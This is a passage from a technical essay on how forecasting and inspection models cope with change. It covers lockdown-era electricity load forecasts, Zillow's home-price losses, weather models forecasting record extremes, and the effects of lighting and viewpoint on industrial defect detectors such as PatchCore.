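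Load forecasts went badly wrong in spring 2020. The first German lockdown lasted from 22 March to 4 May and the French one from 17 March to 10 May. Load fell sharply and then recovered quickly, almost to its old level in France. Forecasts made during the drop predicted unrealistically low load for much of the following year.

The researchers then built a version with the lockdown dates, which they called an oracle because it used dates that nobody could have known when making the forecasts. It estimated that a lockdown lowered load by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, and otherwise forecast a level close to the one before the pandemic. Average errors over all the test forecasts, most of which had nothing to do with spring 2020, were as follows:

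| | With level | Without level | With level and lockdown dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.761 GW | 3.527 GW | 3.601 GW |
| Germany | 2.324 GW | 2.404 GW | 2.292 GW |

In Germany, the version with the lockdown dates was the best of the three. In France, it was better than the original but worse than a model that made no allowance for changes in the level. This is probably because it assumed that every lockdown had the same effect, although people behaved differently in later lockdowns than in the first.

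The model was more accurate without the level in most of the 24 countries, but Zimmermann and Ziel argue for keeping it because lasting changes in demand do happen, and the German results give them some support. I don't think any fixed rule resolves this, because the data up to April 2020 look the same whether the drop will last six weeks or six years. A forecaster who gave the French drop a 25% chance of lasting would minimise the expected squared error by carrying forward a quarter of it, 1.4 GW, although that forecast would be wrong whether or not the drop lasted.

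### Zillow Offers

House prices provided a costlier example in 2021. Zillow, an American property website, had launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners and resell them. Its offers depended on a forecast of each home's sale price three to six months later. In November 2021 the company closed the programme, cut about 2,000 jobs and announced a write-down of more than $500 million, GeekWire reported.

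Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". He said the pandemic had frozen the market and then sent prices up while supply and demand were out of balance. The programme's results, he said, had been both above and below Zillow's predictions. By the autumn the market was cooling. The investment bank KeyBanc examined 650 of Zillow's homes and found 66% of them listed for less than Zillow had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%.

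Forecast error alone would produce such losses, but so would a selection effect that needs no break. Owners know things about their homes that a model doesn't, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose that half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that the model is right on average. If owners accept 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, the company buys from 10% of owners, and three quarters of its purchases are overpriced. It overpays by

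$$0.75 \times 5\% - 0.25 \times 5\% = 2.5\%$$

on average. Now let the market weaken, so that every offer is four percentage points higher relative to the home's value. With the same acceptance rates the average overpayment rises to 6.5%, of which 4 points come from the forecast error and 2.5 from selection. In practice more owners would accept, so the company would buy the most homes when its forecasts were worst.

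The acceptance rates are invented, though the 10% total matches the share of serious sellers Zillow said it had converted. Barton did not estimate the selection effect in his quoted explanations, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the losses. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, but that may reflect a plan to grow as much as owners' eagerness to sell.

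Some causes of the closure had little to do with the model. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies when it paused new purchases shortly beforehand. It sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, and its stock tripled to 9,790. Because of the delays, Zillow also held homes for longer and so had to rely on forecasts further ahead. Barton added that the business would be consistently profitable only at a scale that required too much capital. Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin ran similar programmes in the same market and had announced no such pause, which suggests that hard-to-predict prices were not the only cause.

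### Pretrained forecasters in live tests

Since then, forecasters have gained time-series foundation models, which take recent history as input and so might adapt to a break without retraining. Their test scores are hard to trust, however. Developers pretrain them on large public datasets, and the usual benchmarks also take their test periods from public data, so a model may already have seen the answers, a problem called contamination. Even without such overlap, a developer who picks the best of several versions by their benchmark scores gains an unfair advantage.

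A live benchmark avoids it by collecting each forecast before the outcome exists. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, do this with activity on the software platform GitHub. They count new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and stars for 400 popular projects, and ask for hourly, daily, weekly and monthly forecasts. In results up to 12 February 2026, four pretrained models took the top four places, ahead of seven simpler methods. The pretrained models' median errors were 21% to 39% lower than those of a rule that always predicts zero, while every simpler method did worse than that rule. (Many of these counts are small, so zero is a better guess than it sounds.)

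Garza and colleagues argue that contamination is a risk in fixed benchmarks but don't measure how much it inflates scores. Their own test had been running for only a few days on the hourly series and a few months on the monthly ones. That is long enough to show that the models can forecast data they have never seen, but not whether they keep their lead after a break.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cover more subjects in *LiveHouse-TS*. They set up 17 live datasets and scored the 10 that arrived reliably, which include temperatures, air pollution, river flow, wave height, earthquakes, Bitcoin prices and visits to a Wikipedia page. After comparing eight pretrained models with four classical methods over about a month in mid-2026, they conclude that pretrained models generalise to real future data. The evidence for this is good. On root mean squared error, the three best pretrained models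 had average ranks between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 12, while the best classical method had 7.45. Memorised answers can't explain the result, and it agrees with the GitHub result, which came from very different data. Pretraining doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, though, since one of the eight, Toto-1.0, came last on this measure.

The same paper reports that live testing overturned the established rankings, but the evidence for this claim is much weaker. The models were compared using a score for probabilistic forecasts that rewards a range of likely values for being narrow and for containing the outcome. On this score, Chronos-2 ranked first in each of three fixed benchmarks, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the main live results, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 led, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked in the last two places among the pretrained models. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal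 mostly to differences in how well the models handle drift.

But models can join a live benchmark at different times and so face different test periods. An appendix to the paper corrects for this by comparing each pair of models only on forecasts that both made. There, Chronos-2 again ranks first, followed by TiRex and then Moirai-2.0. The individual scores also look odd. On Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2 had an average percentage error of 1.0% and Moirai-2.0 had 0.8%, yet Chronos-2's probabilistic score was 14 times worse. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference in scale or test period than from a difference in quality. Rankings did change from week to week, with the lead passing between four models in four weeks, but these changes fall short of a reversal.

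The live data also contained a few abrupt changes. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly, all the models the paper highlights reacted too slowly and forecast too much water. Several also underestimated a sharp rise in air pollution. These are single examples, but the errors resemble those in the load forecasts of March 2020.

### False signs of a break

Natural breaks are rare, so Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, made artificial ones. They tested 21 models, three of them pretrained, on six datasets of electricity and weather measurements. Each model made one forecast from a clean history and another from a damaged copy, with four types of damage at five levels of severity:

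| Damage to the history | Cases where error rose at least tenfold |
|---|---|
| A brief spike, shifted or stretched in time | 0 |
| Series that normally move together stop doing so | 0 |
| A change of trend, cycle and volatility, with data missing around the change | 537 |
| A faulty sensor whose errors spread to other series | 347 |

Under the two mild types, the models that were best on clean data stayed best, with rank correlations above 0.9. Under the two severe types, the correlation was close to zero, so accuracy on clean data was almost useless for predicting which model would perform well.

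Error grew most for the three pretrained models. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error of all 21 models on clean histories, but damaged ones multiplied its error by 555 on average. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, had mediocre accuracy on clean data, but its error grew by a factor of only 1.07. Error also grew sharply for a method without pretraining, a rule that just repeats the last value, where the factor was 106.

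That rule helps explain the result. Zhao and colleagues damaged only the history and left the future unchanged, so the correct response was always to ignore the apparent change. The test therefore favors models that barely react to recent inputs over those that follow them closely. In a real lockdown, the change continues into the future, and a model that barely reacted would keep forecasting the old load. The test measures resistance to false signs of a break, which matters when sensors fail, but it can't show which models would handle a real break.

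Neither live benchmark's published results yet cover a break as large as the lockdowns. Running today's pretrained models on the load data of 2020 would not settle how well they forecast after such a break, because they may have been trained on those data, which have been public for years.

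## Forecasts of events more extreme than any on record

A lockdown changes how people use electricity, but a record-breaking heat wave can arise from the same physics as a milder one. Weather offers the most evidence on whether models trained on past data can forecast such events, because thousands of places set local records every year and forecasters also run physics-based models that don't learn from past cases in the same way.

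### The extrapolation argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A trained model knows only the cases in its training history.
2. A record-breaking event lies outside those cases.
3. A model can't predict well outside the cases it knows.

If all three are true, the model must fail on record-breaking events. The statistician Sebastian Engelke makes a milder version of this argument in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, saying that AI weather models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

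The first premise is nearly true of the best-known AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They contain no equations of atmospheric motion and learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that extends back before 1979. But ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model, so some physics reaches the AI models through their training data.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new record in one place may resemble weather that a globally trained model has seen elsewhere. A temperature of 40°C was new to London in 2022, but not to Madrid. "Outside" is also hard to define. One common definition counts a new case as outside if it isn't a weighted average of past cases. Weather has so many variables that almost every new day would be outside by this definition, yet AI models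 forecast ordinary days very well.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. Suppose a load model has seen no day above 38°C. If it uses a straight line, it will forecast more demand at 40°C than at 38°C. If it averages the most similar past days, its forecast can't exceed the highest load among them. Either could be right, depending on how many air conditioners are still switched off at 38°C. Neural networks can be worse than both. Slides that Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2026 show several that fit their training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily beyond it. So the argument gives good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove a model must fail.

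### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test to find such a failure, reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test years 2018 and 2020 counted as a record, so even a mild day in January could set a heat record.

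In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer weather events, because one heat wave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single number for each place and time. Across all of 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), with the largest advantage at short lead times.

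The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the models had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same data. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted Engelke's conclusion that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

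### Why a good average looks too low

Developers often train deterministic AI models to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows.

Suppose the record is 40°C, and a forecaster has exactly the same information two days before each of ten different days. The temperature reaches 36°C on eight of these days, 41°C on one and 43°C on one, for an average of 37.2°C. Forecasting 37.2°C every time gives a mean squared error of 5.96, compared with 7.4 for forecasting 36°C every time.

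This forecast never predicts a record, although one day in five sets one. On the two record days, it is too low by 4.8 degrees on average. On the day that beats the record by three degrees, it is too low by 5.8. The underestimate grows with the margin, just as it did for the AI models, but here there is no cap and the forecaster knows the exact probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that the average of the outcomes above some limit is higher than the average of all outcomes, and that raising the limit never shrinks the gap.

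*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, the best possible forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, and a forecast that added a large constant to it had an error of 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. In the ten-day example, someone who forecast 42°C every day would be wrong by only one degree on each record day.

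The same problem arises in forecasts of shop sales. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, notes that every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, since nobody forecasts negative sales. He recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome, so that a manager checks whether items forecast to sell ten sold ten on average. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran a similar check on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors.

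Averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records. It also fits the results of *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026), which tested six AI models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. Several matched or beat physics-based forecasts of temperature, but most underestimated the peaks of extreme heat. ECMWF's model detected a larger share of the extremes than any of the six.

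But averaging alone doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. HRES is a single simulation, so it gives one possible outcome instead of an average. A forecaster who picks one of the ten days at random and forecasts its temperature predicts records at the right frequency, but has a mean squared error of 30 on the record days, compared with 24 for one who always forecasts the average. A single simulation with no better information therefore has larger errors than an ideal average, even on records alone. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about these events, a bias toward extremes, or verification data that favoured it. Its advantage was also largest at short lead times, where averaging should matter least because there is little uncertainty to average over.

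### Scoring the days without records

A fairer test uses probabilities and includes the days when no record occurred. Many weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the ensemble gives a new record a 20% probability.

The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are. If $p$ is the forecast probability of a record, and $o$ is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one case is

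$$BS = (p-o)^2$$

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes beyond the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or threshold-weighted CRPS, takes this into account. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, $y$ the actual temperature and $t$ the old record. The score is

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^\infty \left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

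where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature was $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. This amounts to calculating a Brier score for every temperature above the record and adding them up. Lower is better for both scores. In the ten-day example, they come out as follows:

| Forecast issued every day | Brier score, record days only | Brier score, all days | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days |
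|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 36°C, 10% of 41°C, 10% of 43°C (the truth) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 42°C for certain | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 37.2°C for certain | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% chance of 36°C, 20% of 46°C | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Predicting a record every day gives a perfect Brier score on the record days but the worst score overall. The last forecast gives the right probability of a record but predicts record temperatures that are far too high. Its Brier score matches that of the true probabilities, but its threshold-weighted CRPS is worse than that of a forecast that never predicts a record.

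Both scores are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. This holds only if we score every case, because scoring only the days that turned out to be extreme rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of an extreme.

A deterministic forecast has no probabilities to score, so *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) derived them from the temperatures that followed each model's forecasts of a given size. In the ten-day example, this would turn every forecast of 37.2°C into a 20% chance of a record. With these probabilities, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall, at every lead time tested. GraphCast's forecasts of extremes were too mild, but they contained more information than HRES's about when extremes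 would occur.

Biegert and colleagues derived these probabilities from the same year they used for scoring, so nobody could have issued them at the time. The result therefore measures how useful the forecasts could have been. The extrapolation argument is correct about this method, which gives probability only to temperatures that have already occurred. If someone derived the probabilities from past years instead, every new record would get a probability of zero.

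### Ensembles in 2022

Newer AI models produce ensembles themselves, and in October 2026 two groups reported how these ensembles handle record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts up to five days ahead for all land areas in 2022. It kept 1979–2017 as the period that defined the records.

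Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble forecast temperatures that were too low, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

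These percentages count only cases where a record occurred, so they favour any ensemble with a wide enough spread or hot enough forecasts. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, based on its errors from 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member fell to between 9% and 16%, as good as WeatherNext 2's, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

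The Brier score is better evidence because it penalises those false alarms. For heat records forecast three days ahead, the corrected ensemble scored 14% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, WeatherGen scored 21% better and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better. The AI models were also well calibrated. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast, and 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected ensemble forecast.

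This is a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. A temperature in 2022 could therefore exceed the 1979–2017 record even though the model's training data included a hotter day in the same place.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used records from 1979–2021, which removes this problem. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble on cold and wind as well as heat, at lead times of two to ten days. They measured how far each event went beyond the record in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month.

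At two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. At ten days, the improvements shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind records at two days, three of the four AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse. The wind advantage also shrank as winds exceeded the record by more. At ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

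For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record. At two standard deviations beyond it, their forecasts were 55% to 62% better at two days ahead. This estimate is uncertain because only 28 observations in the whole year were that extreme, and some of them probably belong to the same heat wave. Most of the improvement came from cases where temperatures did not get that high. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extremes more than eight times as often as they happened, and the AI ensembles gave fewer false alarms. For the 28 extremes that did occur, WeatherNext 2's full range of forecast temperatures scored 18% worse than ECMWF's.

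Forecasting rare events well includes avoiding false alarms, but a city that wants warning of unprecedented heat also needs a model that does well when the heat arrives. The results for deep cold are more reassuring. All four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the cold records that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

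### Which data count as the truth

Measurements don't cover every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate of what the weather was. They can use ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. When they checked HRES and two AI models against the operational analysis alone, HRES still performed best.

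Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to these deterministic models for 2020, on a coarser grid, and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The forecasts and the selected records stayed the same. Two days ahead, the root mean squared errors were:

| | Heat records, ERA5 | Heat records, operational analysis | Wind records, ERA5 | Wind records, operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
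| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES ranks last of the four when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against the operational analysis. The ranking for cold also reverses. HRES shares a model and starting point with the operational analysis, while the AI models were trained on ERA5, so each scores best against the dataset it is more closely related to. I think this explains much of HRES's advantage on temperature records, especially at short lead times. It doesn't explain the wind results, since HRES has the smallest errors on observed wind records against either dataset.

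The replies depend on this choice as well. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5 contained 622,799. Only 317,268 were in both. When they switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at three days ahead, though not at three and a half. (The first of these lead times falls at night over most of the world's land, and the second during the day.)

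Weather stations provide a more independent test, since neither AI model had trained directly on their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. This is good evidence that its advantage is real. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and just over 60% were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble.

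### How far the weather results reach

Heat records are a counterexample to the claim that trained models must fail on unprecedented events, but narrower concerns remain. Deterministic AI models give forecasts that are too mild on record days, which matters to anyone who uses those numbers directly as warnings. Their errors on observed wind records also look like a real weakness. There is almost no evidence about the events that go furthest beyond the record, where the extrapolation argument is most plausible.

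The tests also cover very few years. Both October studies used only 2022 for their main results, as did *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026), a November study. Another year, with different heat waves, might favour a different model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that only a handful explicitly addressed record-breaking events. Physics World reported that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

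Weather is also unusually well suited to extrapolation. The laws of physics stay the same when a record is broken, so a relation learned from heat waves in Spain can help forecast one in England. A record heat wave is therefore closer to a covariate shift than to a concept shift. The AI models also start each forecast from a new estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which physics-based systems help produce.

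Financial markets do not follow fixed laws. A record fall in house prices may come with new lending rules, and because there is only one world economy, a model cannot have been trained on the same crash elsewhere. Some forecasts also influence their own outcomes. Lerch and colleagues give the example of business forecasts, which affect the products a company develops or advertises.

New attacks are harder still to detect, because they can keep every measurement of network traffic within its usual range. Even a perfect ability to extrapolate to larger values would not help a model with such an attack.

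## Quality inspection when normal products or defects change

On a production line, good parts can start to look different and defects can take new forms, and both changes matter to an inspection agent. A supervised classifier, such as the circuit-board model at Siemens, can pass a fault unlike any in its labelled examples. A one-class detector can catch such a fault, but it can also reject good parts that look different under a new lamp.

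*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports two weaknesses in detectors tested on photographs of aircraft engine blades. Detectors that compared each blade with normal ones marked undamaged areas as defective when the camera angle changed. Two detectors trained on artificial defects tended to miss real ones. For one of these, the artificial defects had been pasted mostly onto the background, where they are easy to spot and teach a model little about damaged blades.

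Real defects would be better training examples, but factories have few of them and can't list every type in advance. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) notes that most recent datasets contain four or five types of defect, while a real line can produce more than 20. Even many real examples may not help much. On a dataset with that variety of defects, two supervised models trained with 1,000 defective images reached AUCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, while PatchCore, a one-class detector trained without any, reached 88.0%. The researchers did not run the harder test, on defect types missing from the training data, because the supervised models already did too poorly on familiar types.

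### How PatchCore scores a part

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which works as follows:

1. A neural network that other researchers trained on everyday photographs processes each image of a good part. Its middle layers produce a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each small patch of the image. The last layers would lose local detail and are too specialised in everyday objects.
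2. PatchCore averages each vector with those of neighbouring patches, so that small displacements matter less.
3. It stores the vectors from all the good parts in a memory bank. In the version that *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes, each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 images produce some 200,000 vectors.
4. To save time, it keeps only some of them. It repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already picked, so that the smaller bank still covers the whole range of normal appearance.
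5. For each patch of a new part, it finds the distance to the nearest stored vector. The largest of these distances is the part's score.

If $P(x)$ is the set of patch vectors of image $x$, and $M$ is the memory bank, then

$$s(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\ \min_{m\in M}\ \lVert p-m\rVert$$

Roth and colleagues also raise the score somewhat when the nearest stored vector is itself unusual. Because the score is a maximum, one scratched patch is enough to reject a part. The patch distances form a map that shows an inspector where the defect is.

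### What a dimmer lamp does

Consider an invented part with three patches, each described by two numbers, its brightness and its roughness. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.) The memory bank contains (10, 2), (12, 2) and (20, 5), and the agent rejects any part that scores above 3. Then the lamp dims, which lowers the brightness of every patch by 4:

| Part | Patches under the old lamp | Score, old lamp | Score, dim lamp |
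|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (10, 2), (12, 3), (20, 5) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Scratched | (10, 2), (12, 7), (20, 5) | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Bright stain | (10, 2), (16, 2), (20, 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The dim lamp changes every patch's distance, and the agent now rejects all three parts. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would let the good part through again, but also the stained one. No threshold can separate the two, because the dim lamp gives the stain the brightness of a normal patch and makes the normal patches around it look abnormal.

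*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a shift raises anomaly scores overall, but by different amounts for different patches. A shift can also sharply increase false positives. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) set the threshold of a similar memory-bank detector so that it rejected 5% of good bottles. With random noise added to the images, it rejected all the good bottles.

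### Separating shift from harder tasks

Evidence for this problem usually comes from comparing a detector's scores across benchmarks. The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 images of 15 kinds of objects and textures. PatchCore's AUC is 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, the single-blade part of the engine-blade dataset. Its defect-localisation score falls from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on the benchmark's successor, MVTec AD 2. This score measures how much of each defective region the detector marks, averaged over thresholds that flag up to 30% of defect-free pixels.

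Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, point out that these gaps reflect both distribution shift and other differences between the benchmarks. For MVTec AD 2, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, deliberately chose transparent and overlapping objects, normal products that vary a lot, and extremely small defects, most of which would be difficult under any lighting.

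Zhang and colleagues divided their blade images by condition, which gives a better comparison. The figures are AUCs:

| | Same as training | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |

Even when conditions match the training images, PatchCore's AUC is 24 points below its MVTec AD result, so about 85% of the 28-point gap can't be due to distribution shift. New lighting lowered PatchCore's AUC by less than one point.

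But the other two detectors did better under new lighting than under the old, which suggests that the groups of images weren't equally difficult. A different mix of defects could cause this, since the AUC of Muhamath's basic detector ranged from 54% for heat damage to 89% for blades struck by foreign objects. The figures therefore don't show that a change in lighting is harmless. The evidence that a new viewpoint hurts performance is stronger, because the loss is larger and affects all three detectors.

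MVTec AD 2 has a cleaner test for lighting, with the same scenes photographed under regular lighting and under a mixture of regular and changed lighting. The organisers of a yearly competition called the VAND challenge used it in 2025. They ranked entries by an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate for individual pixels and, unlike AUC, requires the detector to fix a threshold. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, give the results for the 2025 entries and older detectors, and the last row comes from an entry in the 2026 challenge:

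| | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Reverse distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL (first in 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Changing the lighting alone more than halved MSFlow's score. PatchCore's score fell only slightly, but it was already low. The mixed set contains some images taken under regular lighting, so these averages understate the effect of the changed lighting.

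The 2026 challenge required entrants to use the same design and settings for all eight products. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) kept PatchCore's memory bank, used a newer pretrained network, and randomly brightened or darkened the training images by up to 20%. Its detector beat the best 2025 entry under both kinds of lighting, but its score fell 3.1 points under mixed lighting, compared with 2.4 for the older entry. Most of the progress since 2025 therefore seems to come from better defect detection rather than better handling of new lighting. Results also varied greatly by product. Under mixed lighting, SuperADD's score rose from 73.8% to 74.3% for rice but fell from 11.6% to 0.4% for cans.

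The type of lighting change matters too. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reported results by lighting condition for two versions of another detector on MVTec AD 2. Overexposure raised AUC by about one point in both versions, while a different lighting change lowered it by 1.7 points in one and 5.1 in the other. Accuracy in locating defects fell more in the version with the 1.7-point drop. Each comparison used only 4 to 12 normal images per product and condition, so the individual differences are noisy.

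### Moving cameras and mixed conditions

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, studied detecting missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it or shrank it as if the camera had moved back, then ranked all the images together. The detectors that compare parts with normal images lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUC. CSAD, one of the strongest, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%.

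Such a test compares the scores of good parts in dark images with those of defective parts in bright ones, and many altered images of good parts scored higher than the typical unaltered image of a defective part. A factory where sunlight changes during a shift has the same problem if it uses a single threshold all day.

Efe and Temizel's alternative starts from a written description of each product. A language model proposes ways a product could violate the description, an image editor applies them to photographs of good parts, and a classifier learns to tell the edited images from the originals. Lighting and camera position are nearly the same in both sets of images, so they are little use to the classifier. Even without darkened or shrunken images in training, its AUC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5% in the mixed test. However, the approach needs a person who can describe the product fully,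 and, like other supervised classifiers, it may do poorly on faults unlike those it was trained on. The darkening and shrinking were also digital, so the result may not carry over to changes in real lamps and cameras.

Lighting and camera position can also hide defects. In *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 kinds of lighting. To check which defects were detectable, they trained neural networks on labelled defects. The networks reliably found the defect in only about 75% of images of defective objects. If a scratch leaves no trace in the image, changing the detector or its threshold won't help.

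### False rejects and missed defects

A factory can catch more defects by lowering its detector's threshold, but it then rejects more good parts. AUC averages over all thresholds, but a factory has to choose one. Baitieva and colleagues at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo therefore measured how many good parts a detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of defects.

On Valeo's dataset of real production defects, PatchCore had the highest AUC of eight one-class detectors, at 88.0%, but it passed only 16.5% of good parts when its threshold was set to catch about 98% of defects. MMR had a slightly lower AUC of 87.6% and passed 27.6% of good parts at the same detection rate. If 100 of 10,000 parts were defective, each detector would catch 98 of them, but PatchCore would also reject about 8,270 good parts and MMR about 7,170. People would then have to reinspect most of the parts.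 These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight.

Results were better on some other products. On a dataset of three industrial products, PatchCore passed 67.3% of good parts at the same rate of missed defects. Doubling the image resolution in each direction raised its average across several datasets from 40.9% to 60.0%, so part of the problem is that small defects are hard to see.

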